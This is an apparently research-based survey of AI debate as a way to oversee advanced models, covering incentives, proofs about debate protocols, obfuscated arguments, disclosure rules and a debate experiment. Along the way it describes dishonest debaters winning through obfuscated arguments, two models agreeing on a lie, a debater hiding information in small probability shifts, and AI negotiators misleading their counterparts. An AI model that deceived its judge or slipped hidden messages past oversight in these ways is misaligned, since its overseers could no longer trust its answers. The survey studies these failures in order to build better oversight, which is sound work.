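In the 2018 proposal, whatever one debater gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both when both seemed honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and two models could get the reward by agreeing on a lie.

Opposed interests may not be enough to keep the opponent able to catch lies throughout training. Once both models are honest, neither practices catching lies, and they may lose the skill. One could then start lying again and win until the other relearned the skill. Irving and colleagues suggest that developers could train each model against a range of opponents from earlier in training, though they don't claim this always works.

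A debater who is behind may also have a reason to mislead, because a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. A losing Go player may start a risky fight for the same reason. Such gambles are less attractive if the judge gives graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, but the judge then has to make finer judgments.

### Reaching a claim the judge can check, and getting it right

Splitting a sum always leads to a single number, but Irving and colleagues also consider a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debaters trace that lemma back to a single inference. The judge may not know what a "free functor" is, but it can still see that if all free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique, then free functors are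 unique. Alice can't then dispute an earlier line, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, since a flaw might be in terms the judge doesn't understand.

Some knowledge may not break down into steps. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data. The judge would have to go through that data to check the rule. An honest debater could therefore be right but unable to reduce the argument to a small claim the judge can check.

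The judge can go wrong even on a small claim, as did the judge that imagined a special case for n = 0 in a program that had none. Its prior beliefs can also mislead it, since Bob's case may depend on a fact that both debaters accept but the judge does not. UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out over training but is concerned about consistent ones. If the judge of the accounts always misread a 7 as a 1, Alice could claim that an entry of 7 was 1 and win with a total that was 6 too low, even though Bob had found the error and pointed to it.

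### An error that nobody can locate

Bob could follow the error in the accounts because he had added up the numbers himself. Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to be copies of the same model, so that neither could tell lies that the other was too weak to refute. But equal ability doesn't help Bob if Alice doesn't know where her error is either.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can feasibly find the few false steps that invalidate it. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. One debater, Alice, claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which.

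Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge why his failure to find the error means so little. Their physics debates worried them more, because they could construct arguments of this kind for every problem they studied and could not see how a judge would tell these arguments from honest ones. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who submits one gigantic function. It is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where.

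Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. She and her opponent Bob both know from other evidence that exactly one step is false, but neither knows which. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. If he picks one for the judge to check, it will be true 99.9% of the time and Alice will win. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve his odds, because he has to guess which half contains the false step about ten times in a row.

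Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are true and Bob is the liar. He can also say that there is an error somewhere and that he can't locate it. The judge learns little by checking 100 steps at random and finding them all true, since an argument with one false step would pass the same test 90% of the time. A judge that initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should now give it about 53%.

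The table gives J, the measure of discrimination, for several policies that the judge could adopt.

| Judge's policy | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the one step Bob picks is false | 100% | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Reject whenever Bob alleges an error | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Check 100 random steps | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Check all 1,000 steps | 100% | 0% | 1 |

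If the judge trusts such arguments by default, training will reward Alice for making them, whether or not her conclusions are true. If it distrusts them by default, Bob can defeat any long argument by alleging an error without having to find it, and training will reward him for false objections. The judge could also refuse to give a verdict. Barnes, in the online discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, agreed that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated keeps out lies, but it also throws away honest arguments. The judge would be left with the short arguments, for which it needed the least help. Checking every step works, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this loses the efficiency gained by splitting up the problem.

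These arguments can be easy to produce. To defend a false claim F, Alice can pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two must be false, but she doesn't have to know which. She can defend each of them the same way, using a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

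The PSPACE result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with the resources they have. The two had hoped for far more from debate, though it might still help with arguments too long for a person to check unaided.

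An honest debater could avoid this problem if it could convince the judge that any flaw in its argument would be easy to find. Often it can't, because an expert's confidence may come from having worked through hundreds of similar problems, which is hard to convey in a debate. Honest arguments written for a layman also become long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the reasoning expanded. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

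How hard an argument is to check depends on more than its length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain claim. If she counts 50 in favour, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority, and her opponent, Bob, might have to check all 50 to find it. If she counts 66 and the claim is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, and Bob has a better than 95% chance of finding one by checking ten at random. Later protocols try to avoid obfuscation by requiring arguments that, like the second count, don't depend on every step being right.

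It is uncertain how often the problem would arise with AI debaters. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes thought her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that most experiments since hers had been too small to detect the problem, so its absence from their results is little reassurance.

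An opponent's ability to find a false step, and its incentive to expose one, depend on the debaters and how developers train and reward them. Getting the right verdict on the final claim depends on the judge, and more capable debaters could make a wrong verdict more likely by getting better at finding claims that the judge misjudges. Narrowing the dispute depends on both, since the debaters have to break the argument into pieces that this particular judge can follow. The premise that a false answer rests on a false step depends on the subject under debate and the rules for arguing about it, not directly on the debaters or the judge. A more careful judge would not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments unless it could check every step. Nor would a more skilful opponent help if the judge didn't recognise an exposed error.

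## What has been proved about debate protocols

Theorems about debate show that the honest debater wins under certain assumptions. They prove parts of the informal argument for debate, mainly how an opponent finds a false step and how the debaters narrow their dispute. Nearly all of them assume that the judge decides the last claim correctly.

### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher gives an AI model a plan: search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse the rest. A computer can do the statistics, but somebody has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. The theory treats the plan as a program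 that sends each such question to an oracle, a source of trusted answers that stands for human judgment.

Under this definition, the right answer to the researcher's question is whatever the plan would produce if people answered every question in it. The theorems can therefore protect a judge against a debater who misreports the answers people would give, but not against mistakes in those answers.

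The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, and they are free to lie about their predictions. Only the judge puts questions to real people, and answering those questions is the human labour that the protocols are meant to reduce.

Nobody can write down the rule people use to decide whether a study has a clear flaw, so a proof can't use that rule and must hold for any oracle, whatever answers it gives. Computer scientists say that such a result relativises. The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE does not. Under this theorem, a weak verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single all-powerful but untrusted prover. The method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and the theorem no longer holds when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle.

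Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why a judge has difficulty checking a single prover's claims. If a conclusion holds only when 1,000 oracle answers are all right, one false answer overturns it, and a judge with no help would have to check all 1,000. An opponent who knows which answer is false can point it out. The 2018 result about debate and PSPACE holds for any oracle, which is the formal case for adding an opponent.

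A protocol's guarantee has two parts. Completeness means that if the disputed claim is true, an honest Alice who defends it wins, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest Bob who attacks it wins, whatever Alice does. If the outcome depends partly on chance, "wins" means wins with a stated probability.

### An argument written out in full

The 2018 result allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, so it might hold only for debaters who can search through every possibility. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version for debaters that can do little more than carry out the plan. The protocol has three moves:

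1. Alice writes out every step of the plan with its result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks up that step and the earlier results it uses, and checks it, asking the oracle if the step is a matter of judgment.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it, and Bob can find that step by carrying out the plan himself. For a plan of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of one question, and the judge asks the oracle at most once. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

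This protocol is called debate with cross-examination because the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that can't confer. The judge can also look up single lines without reading the rest. Alice may propose the plan herself if she also writes out an argument that it is good, and Bob can then attack a step of that argument.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes with some probability, as a randomly chosen person would. At each step Alice states that probability, for instance that three-quarters of people would say a study has a clear flaw. She and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together turn her probability into a yes or no, so neither debater controls the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute her probability. The judge then polls people, and Alice wins if the result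 is close enough to the probability she stated.

Small misstatements could still add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore assumes that the plan is K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of every oracle answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ. An average of many people's answers satisfies this with a small K, but whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer flips the result. Under this assumption, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time and a dishonest one at most 40%, and the judge can widen the gap by repeating the debate.

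The number of people in the poll depends on K², not on the length of the plan, but it can still be large. With the published constants and K = 1, Alice's figure has to match the poll to within 1/600, and the judge needs about 20 million answers (192 × 150² × ln 100). Proofs of this kind aren't designed to keep such numbers low, but a "constant" amount of human judgment can still be far more than anyone could collect.

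The tolerance also leaves Alice some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a debater who shifts her probabilities slightly up or down, never by enough to lose, and so conveys information about a matter not under debate. Each step conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The verdict stays correct, but the theorem doesn't cover anything else the judge might learn from the transcript.

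After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the protocol without human judges. Users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected, so they would rely entirely on Bob to object when the answer was wrong.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in February 2026 that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation of s steps, which gives the 23 bits in the earlier example. All but three of the bits identify the disputed step, so doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. For a calculation of about a billion steps, the judge needs to read at most 33 bits.

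The judge can't do much better than this. Suppose the right answer depends on all n input bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can look in fewer than 2^ℓ different places over all possible debates. If that number is less than n, the judge never reads some input bit, and changing that bit would change the right answer without changing the verdict. The judge therefore needs to read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read reduces this by at most about three bits.

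The same method works when the judge would have to do a long calculation. Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a step for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently (everything in PSPACE and slightly more), the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

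These figures measure only how much the judge reads. If Bob points the judge to one line of a thousand-page proof, the judge still has to understand that line. The theorem also assumes that the calculation never consults human judgment, and it is an open question how many human answers would be needed if it did. The debaters save no work, because Alice's transcript is as long as the whole calculation.

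### Estimates in place of accusations

Writing everything out is a heavy burden on Alice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone reviews it. Splitting the claim repeatedly and following one branch is much cheaper, but it allows obfuscated arguments, in which Bob knows that there is an error and can't find it. In their protocol, Bob no longer has to find it:

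1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. If the new estimates imply a different probability for the claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the opposite.
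5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the disputed claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge puts the last claim to the oracle and compares the answer with Bob's probability.

Suppose again that a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, exactly one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Alice splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each block is 90% likely to be sound, because exactly one of the ten contains the error. These estimates are consistent, so Alice can't profit from a contradiction. Whichever block she picks, he gives each tenth of it a 99% chance of being sound, and in the last round he gives each single step 99.9%. Over many such debates, 99.9% of the steps that reach the oracle are true, as he estimated, so Alice's bets earn nothing on average, and she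 could beat him only if she knew where the error was.

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and Bob is lying. He can give the same estimates. Each is slightly too low, but even at the last step Alice can expose an error of only 0.1 percentage points. This true argument is therefore hard to distinguish from the false one under the protocol, so the theorem needs a further assumption about the arguments Alice uses.

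### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. The bound must hold even if the misjudgments are correlated in the most damaging way.

Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most of nine studies support it, and Alice says that six do. Two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, exactly two are wrong every time, and each of the six is wrong a third of the time. Then ε is 1/3, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is 1, and ρ is 3.

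| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All nine steps of a proof are correct | 1 of 9 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 studies support the drug | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 studies support the drug | 2 of 6 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 studies support the drug | 5 of 9 | 1.8 |

For the survey of 99 papers described earlier, ρ is 50 if Alice counts 50 papers in favour and about 3.9 if she counts 66. A programmer can make the claim "this code works" more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the claim doesn't depend on any single test. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserve this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

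The completeness half of the theorem applies when Alice answers correctly, can answer every subclaim she raises, and splits her claims in a ρ-stable way. Her expected payoff over d rounds of splitting is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever strategy Bob uses. Under the soundness half, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob holds her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore earns more by being right more often.

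Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice can't win with a false claim by making an unstable argument. But she loses with a true claim if she can defend it only with unstable arguments. If the stability assumption fails, the judge therefore rejects some true claims but doesn't accept more false ones, which is the safer kind of error when verdicts serve as rewards.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the excess includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Developers also can't build Bob the way the proof does, by correcting his estimates against the true answers, because nobody has those answers. They would have to train him some other way.

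The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities and was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found the error and repaired the proof. The definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

### From equilibrium to dominant strategy

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium, because each driver's best choice is to drive on the left as long as everyone else does. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. Driving on the left isn't dominant, because it would be the wrong choice if everyone else drove on the right.

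The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best reply to it. Alice leads, and in every such equilibrium she answers all but a small share of questions correctly. This result requires that the assumptions about her arguments almost never fail. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 3 and three rounds, they may fail on only about one question in 8,100. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct answer to any particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he may have to learn a new one each time training changes hers.

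In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters on the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim as before, but she also commits to an answer for every subclaim. Bob then calculates ρ for her argument, and she loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debaters repeat the procedure on that subclaim. The oracle checks the last subclaim.

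If Alice says that six of nine studies support the drug, but most of the nine don't, at least two of her six claims must be false. A claim chosen at random from the six is therefore false at least a third of the time. In general, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error, so over d rounds Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. Both results hold for each question.

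Suppose a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of which rests on 99 more, so there are 9,801 claims at the bottom level. Suppose also that ρ is at most 4. One debate then has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a false conclusion, so 72 debates have a 99% chance of catching it, and the judge has to check only 72 of the 9,801 claims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better. If an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every level, then Bob and the judge together need a number of oracle answers proportional to ρ^d, even if Bob is honest. Like all earlier theory of debate, the proof treats human judgment as a black box. A better protocol would have to use information about how people reach their judgments. Li and colleagues doubt that the known methods could work on people, because those methods amount to reading the oracle's code.

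Here Bob only has to know how Alice's subclaims combine and then pick one at random, whereas in the 2018 argument he had to know which of her claims was false. The judge's protection comes mostly from the rule that Alice must use arguments in which errors can't be hidden. Somebody still has to confirm that the subclaims, if true, would settle the claim, and Li and colleagues assume that people can easily do this.

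### Proofs without an opponent

If random checks are enough, a judge may not need an opponent. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able, properly motivated models, one of which is truthful. They instead assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same even when a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. They argue that this assumption is natural when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn means little.

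The advisor first commits to its answers to all the questions in the computation, then proves to the judge that the conclusion follows from them. The judge checks a random sample of the answers against the oracle. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. If ε is 5%, a sample of 60 would include at least one wrong answer more than 95% of the time. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. In one version, it is also multiplied by the number of stages in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

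The advisor must give its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Otherwise it could make those true and lie in the others. The fastest version for robust computations uses cryptography to stop the advisor from changing its answers, so its guarantee holds only against a cheating advisor with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust. It needs only one oracle query, but the oracle must be a simple kind of polynomial. A database can be converted into this form, but as far as anyone knows, human judgment can't be.

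*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to hold the advisor to its answers, which works only because the advisor is software. The judge saves the advisor's state just after the advisor has settled on its answers, asks for one of them, restores the saved state and asks for another. The restored advisor has no record of the judge's other questions, so it can't fit its answers to them. This method uses no cryptography and works even against an advisor with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the advisor can store information anywhere that the judge doesn't also restore.

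Guan and colleagues tested the method on a majority vote over glimpses of a handwritten digit, each showing six pixels, with a small image classifier as the oracle. The judge's program consulted the oracle about 76 times at every size from 256 to 67 million glimpses. At the largest size, it took about an eighth as long as the full computation, while the advisor took about 60 times as long as the full computation.

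These protocols can replace debate only when the entire computation is written in advance as an explicit circuit, whereas Li and colleagues allow Alice to split her claims as the debate goes on. A plan such as the caffeine review might be turned into such a circuit with effort, but few arguments in ordinary language could.

### When the judge is wrong about the final claim

The theorems so far treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so their guarantees can fail when a real judge makes mistakes. If the judge in the example above misjudged 1% of final claims at random, an honest Alice would have a 52% chance of losing at least one of the 72 debates. If a single loss were enough to reject her conclusion, the judge would reject a true conclusion more often than not. Holding more debates and allowing some losses would solve this, because a lying Alice would lose at least 6% of her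 debates and an honest one only about 1%.

Repeating a question doesn't help if people make the same mistake every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for that case. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of at most that fraction of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, he decides the oracle's answer.

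If the assumption holds, the set of questions that people actually get wrong is one that Bob could mark. So an argument that holds up whichever set he marks also holds up against people's errors. Irving states that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has such an argument. For example, if people misjudge all questions about very rare events, she needs an argument that doesn't depend on any of them. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

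Bob can't list his set because there are too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. The judge can ask Cliff whether a given question is in the set, restoring him to the saved state each time, and can test him on a random sample of questions to check that the set isn't too large. Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

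The fraction of questions that people get wrong also depends on which set of questions is counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they may not know the mix that people normally meet. The error rate remains an assumption for either set.

In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no independent right answer to compare with people's answers. As an analogy, Dai imagined an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can put all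 of them in his set. Alice then has little hope unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

Irving replied that there are roughly two ways to choose ε. Developers can sometimes estimate the error rate by comparing people's answers with better ones from larger teams of experts given more time, though this also requires knowing the normal mixture of questions, which is hard. Or they can raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they want done, then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". A value chosen that way may be smaller than people's true error rate. The guarantee would then no longer apply, and nothing in the debates would reveal the problem.

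He didn't answer the analogy, which seems more damaging. Questions about mirror life are surely far less than 1% of the questions people normally face. A Bob who controlled 1% could decide all of them, and Alice could hardly win a debate about mirror life. Developers could instead measure the fraction against questions in biology, but they would then need to know how often people are wrong about biology. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, observed that people also make more mistakes when they are tired or being manipulated. The error rate may therefore depend on the debaters.

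The table compares the assumptions and the work that remains for the judge.

| Protocol | Main assumptions | What the judge must still be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with cross-examination | Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full; both debaters can predict human answers | The one step that Bob names |
| The same, when people disagree | Also, small shifts in opinion have little effect on the outcome | How opinion divides on one question, very precisely |
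| Debate with the fewest bits read | Debaters have unlimited computing power; the calculation involves no human judgment | One step, after reading its address |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims; Bob has more computing power than Alice | One final claim in each debate |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims | One final claim in each of roughly ρ^d debates; whether the subclaims would settle the claim |
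| Single advisor, robust computation | The computation is explicit, fixed in advance and ε-robust | A random sample of answers, roughly in proportion to 1/ε |
| Single advisor with rewinding | The same, and the advisor has no memory outside the saved state | A random sample of answers, roughly in proportion to 1/ε |
| Irving's protocol for systematic errors | People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of a known mixture of questions; debaters have unlimited computing power | Final claims outside Bob's set; whether that set is small enough |

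## Rules on which claims an advisor may use

The protocol of Li and colleagues works mainly by limiting the kinds of argument Alice may use. Experimenters also restrict what advisors can say, usually by simpler means such as checking their quotations. Economists studied how such restrictions affect human speakers long before anyone proposed AI debate, and AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, suggests that two of their models could be useful here. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982, the speaker faces no direct penalty for any claim and the listener can't check it. In verifiable disclosure, which Paul Milgrom analysed in 1981, the speaker can prove true claims or stay silent, but can't prove false ones.

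### When silence is informative

Suppose a seller knows a used car's grade, a whole number from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The buyer will pay according to the grade she expects. If sellers can claim any grade without proof or penalty, every seller says 5, so she ignores the claim and expects the average, 3. Crawford and Sobel found that such claims, known as cheap talk, can convey some information when speaker and listener want similar things, but this seller always wants a higher price.

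Now suppose every seller has an inspector's certificate, which they can show or hide but can't forge.

1. If all sellers hid their certificates, the buyer would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 do better by showing theirs.
2. The buyer realises that a silent seller must have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. The seller with a 3 now does better by showing it.
3. Silence now means a 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 shows it too.
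4. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so silence means a 1.

The buyer learns every grade without trusting anyone. Similarly, if an AI advisor could easily prove a claim that would help its case but doesn't, the judge can suspect that the claim is false.

This reasoning fails if some sellers have no certificate to show. If half of them never received one, and the buyer can't tell which half, sellers who show nothing have an average grade of about 2.6. Sellers with a 1 or 2 can then hide among those who have no certificate. Similarly, a debater limited to 750 characters per turn may have left out a passage because it didn't fit.

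It can also fail when the listener makes a yes-or-no decision, as judges often do. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models a speaker who chooses which true statement to prove to a listener with a limited set of actions, like a prosecutor who presents only the evidence of guilt. Suppose the car has a fixed price and the buyer will take it if she expects a grade of at least 3. If every seller stays silent, she expects exactly 3 and buys. The seller with a 5 has no reason to show the certificate because she will buy anyway, so the seller with a 1 can stay silent and still sell the car.

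The listener also has to be suspicious. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), AI models bargained with each other, and in some cases only one side knew a relevant fact. The informed models rarely lied outright, but they consistently misled the other side or held back information. The uninformed models mostly scored on the credulous side of neutral on the researchers' scale, and made concessions that moved the price against them.

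Finally, the listener has to know what the advisor left out. The buyer knows that cars have grades, but a judge who hasn't read a story doesn't know which passages a debater could have quoted. An opponent who has read the story can point out the omission, so a rule that lets advisors prove their claims should help a judge more in debate than in consultancy.

### An expert and a quack

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who hears only cheap talk but knows a little about the subject. Their main application is a person choosing between two chatbots' answers when only one chatbot has access to the relevant source.

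Suppose the right answer is a percentage, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Two speakers advise a judge: an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing about it. Each wants only to be picked by the judge, who doesn't know which is which. Her own estimate is off by up to 15 points, so if she estimates 40, the answer must lie between 25 and 55. If one speaker says 50 and the other says 80, she picks the first. If they say 50 and 30, both answers fit what she knows, and she can only guess.

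Let e be her largest possible error divided by half the range, here 15/50 or 0.3. In the best equilibrium for the judge, she picks the quack with probability

e/2 − e²/6,

which is 13.5% in this case. It falls to about 5% if her estimate is never off by more than 5 points, and rises to 33% if it can be off by 50.

Answers near the middle are less likely to contradict the judge's estimate, which gives the quack a reason to play safe. The judge can remove this advantage by leaning towards the more extreme answer whenever both fit. This doesn't make her less accurate, because the two answers are then equally likely to be right. The expert now does best by telling the truth, and the quack gains nothing by avoiding extreme answers. Reputation partly restores the incentive to play safe. If the judge starts out 60% sure that the quack is the expert, the quack will stick to the middle two-thirds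 of the range.

Hörner and Onuchic prove that a longer or more elaborate debate would not help this judge identify the expert more often. The result assumes that she must choose one of the speakers and that they can offer her only claims. An expert who hears the quack say 30 can't show her why that is wrong. In the tree case, by contrast, the critic supplied a counterexample that the judge could work through. The limit in this model is therefore a reason to look for rules that let the better-informed advisor prove something.

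### Quotations and fixed sources

The table compares four such rules.

| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The system labels which quotations are genuine | Invented quotations that pass as genuine | Quotations out of context; false statements in the debater's own words |
| Advisors may cite only a fixed source | Appeals to material from elsewhere | Misreadings; errors and gaps in the source |
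| The judge may put a few claims to an oracle | False claims that the judge asks about | Other false claims; true claims that don't bear on the question |
| Only passed checks count towards acceptance | Acceptance because of eloquence or reputation | False claims, with a known maximum probability |

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters mark their quotations from a story that the judge can't read, and a program searches the story for the same words. The judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified. The program checks only the marked quotations. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues adapted this system and told the judge not to trust unverified quotations, including any text in ordinary quotation marks.

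The rule only stops debaters from passing off invented text as a quotation. They can still make unsupported claims, quote "she never opened the letter" without mentioning that the character who says so is lying, or put two quotations together to suggest that one event caused the other. An opponent who knows the story can respond by quoting the surrounding lines. Debaters are also instructed to point out when the other side has offered no quotations, which encourages the judge to treat the lack of quotations as evidence against that side.

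*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) imposes a stricter rule on AI advocates answering questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act of 2006. Other AI models search the Act and put the relevant passages in a shared file. One advocate then argues for the worker and another for the employer, and neither can search for anything else. A program checks that the passages they cite are in the file and contain the words they quote. When the advocates could run their own searches, 6.4% of claims were unsupported, compared with 1.2% when they had only the file.

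Faria and colleagues warn that a claim can have a proper citation and still be wrong. The advocates can also cite only what is in the file. Section 15 of the Act exempts small establishments from sections 12 to 18. If the search found section 12 but missed section 15, the worker's advocate could accurately quote section 12 against a small firm, and the employer's advocate couldn't cite the exemption. A model in the system checks for missing passages and can request another search, but it could miss the omission too.

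Such a rule also has to specify how to treat claims that the source doesn't mention. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of AI judges with a reference text accepted all 300 accurate claims in one test, but also 42 of the 300 that the researchers had corrupted. The reference neither mentioned nor contradicted the false additions. A rule that excludes only contradicted claims would allow such additions, while one that requires support from the source would also exclude any true claims that the source omits.

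### A few questions to an oracle

The experimenter can let the judge check some of the advisors' claims with an oracle instead of restricting what advisors say. In theory, very few checks may be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge can settle a debate about a long calculation by checking one step. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein analysed a listener who hears claims about many features of a situation and can verify one before deciding yes or no. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) explains their finding that the listener gains nothing by committing to a decision rule in advance. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) describes work by Carroll and Egorov on how a listener who can verify only one feature might get a speaker to reveal everything. In these models, the check is always correct and the listener knows exactly what each result implies.

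The experiment with fictional continents tested what happens with a less perfect judge and oracle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of the states, political systems and histories of three continents. The experimenter then generated 106 questions that required combining several facts and left some uncertainty. One asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival. The right answer was that the blockade strengthened the Compact by forcing it to learn to smelt iron, and the wrong answer was that it weakened the Compact by cutting off its supply of tin.

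Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate, for a total of 318 debates. Both had read the description of the continent, but one had to defend the wrong answer. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read the finished transcript but not the description. Before deciding, it could ask an oracle whether the description supported particular statements. The oracle, another copy of the 70B model, had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

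The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
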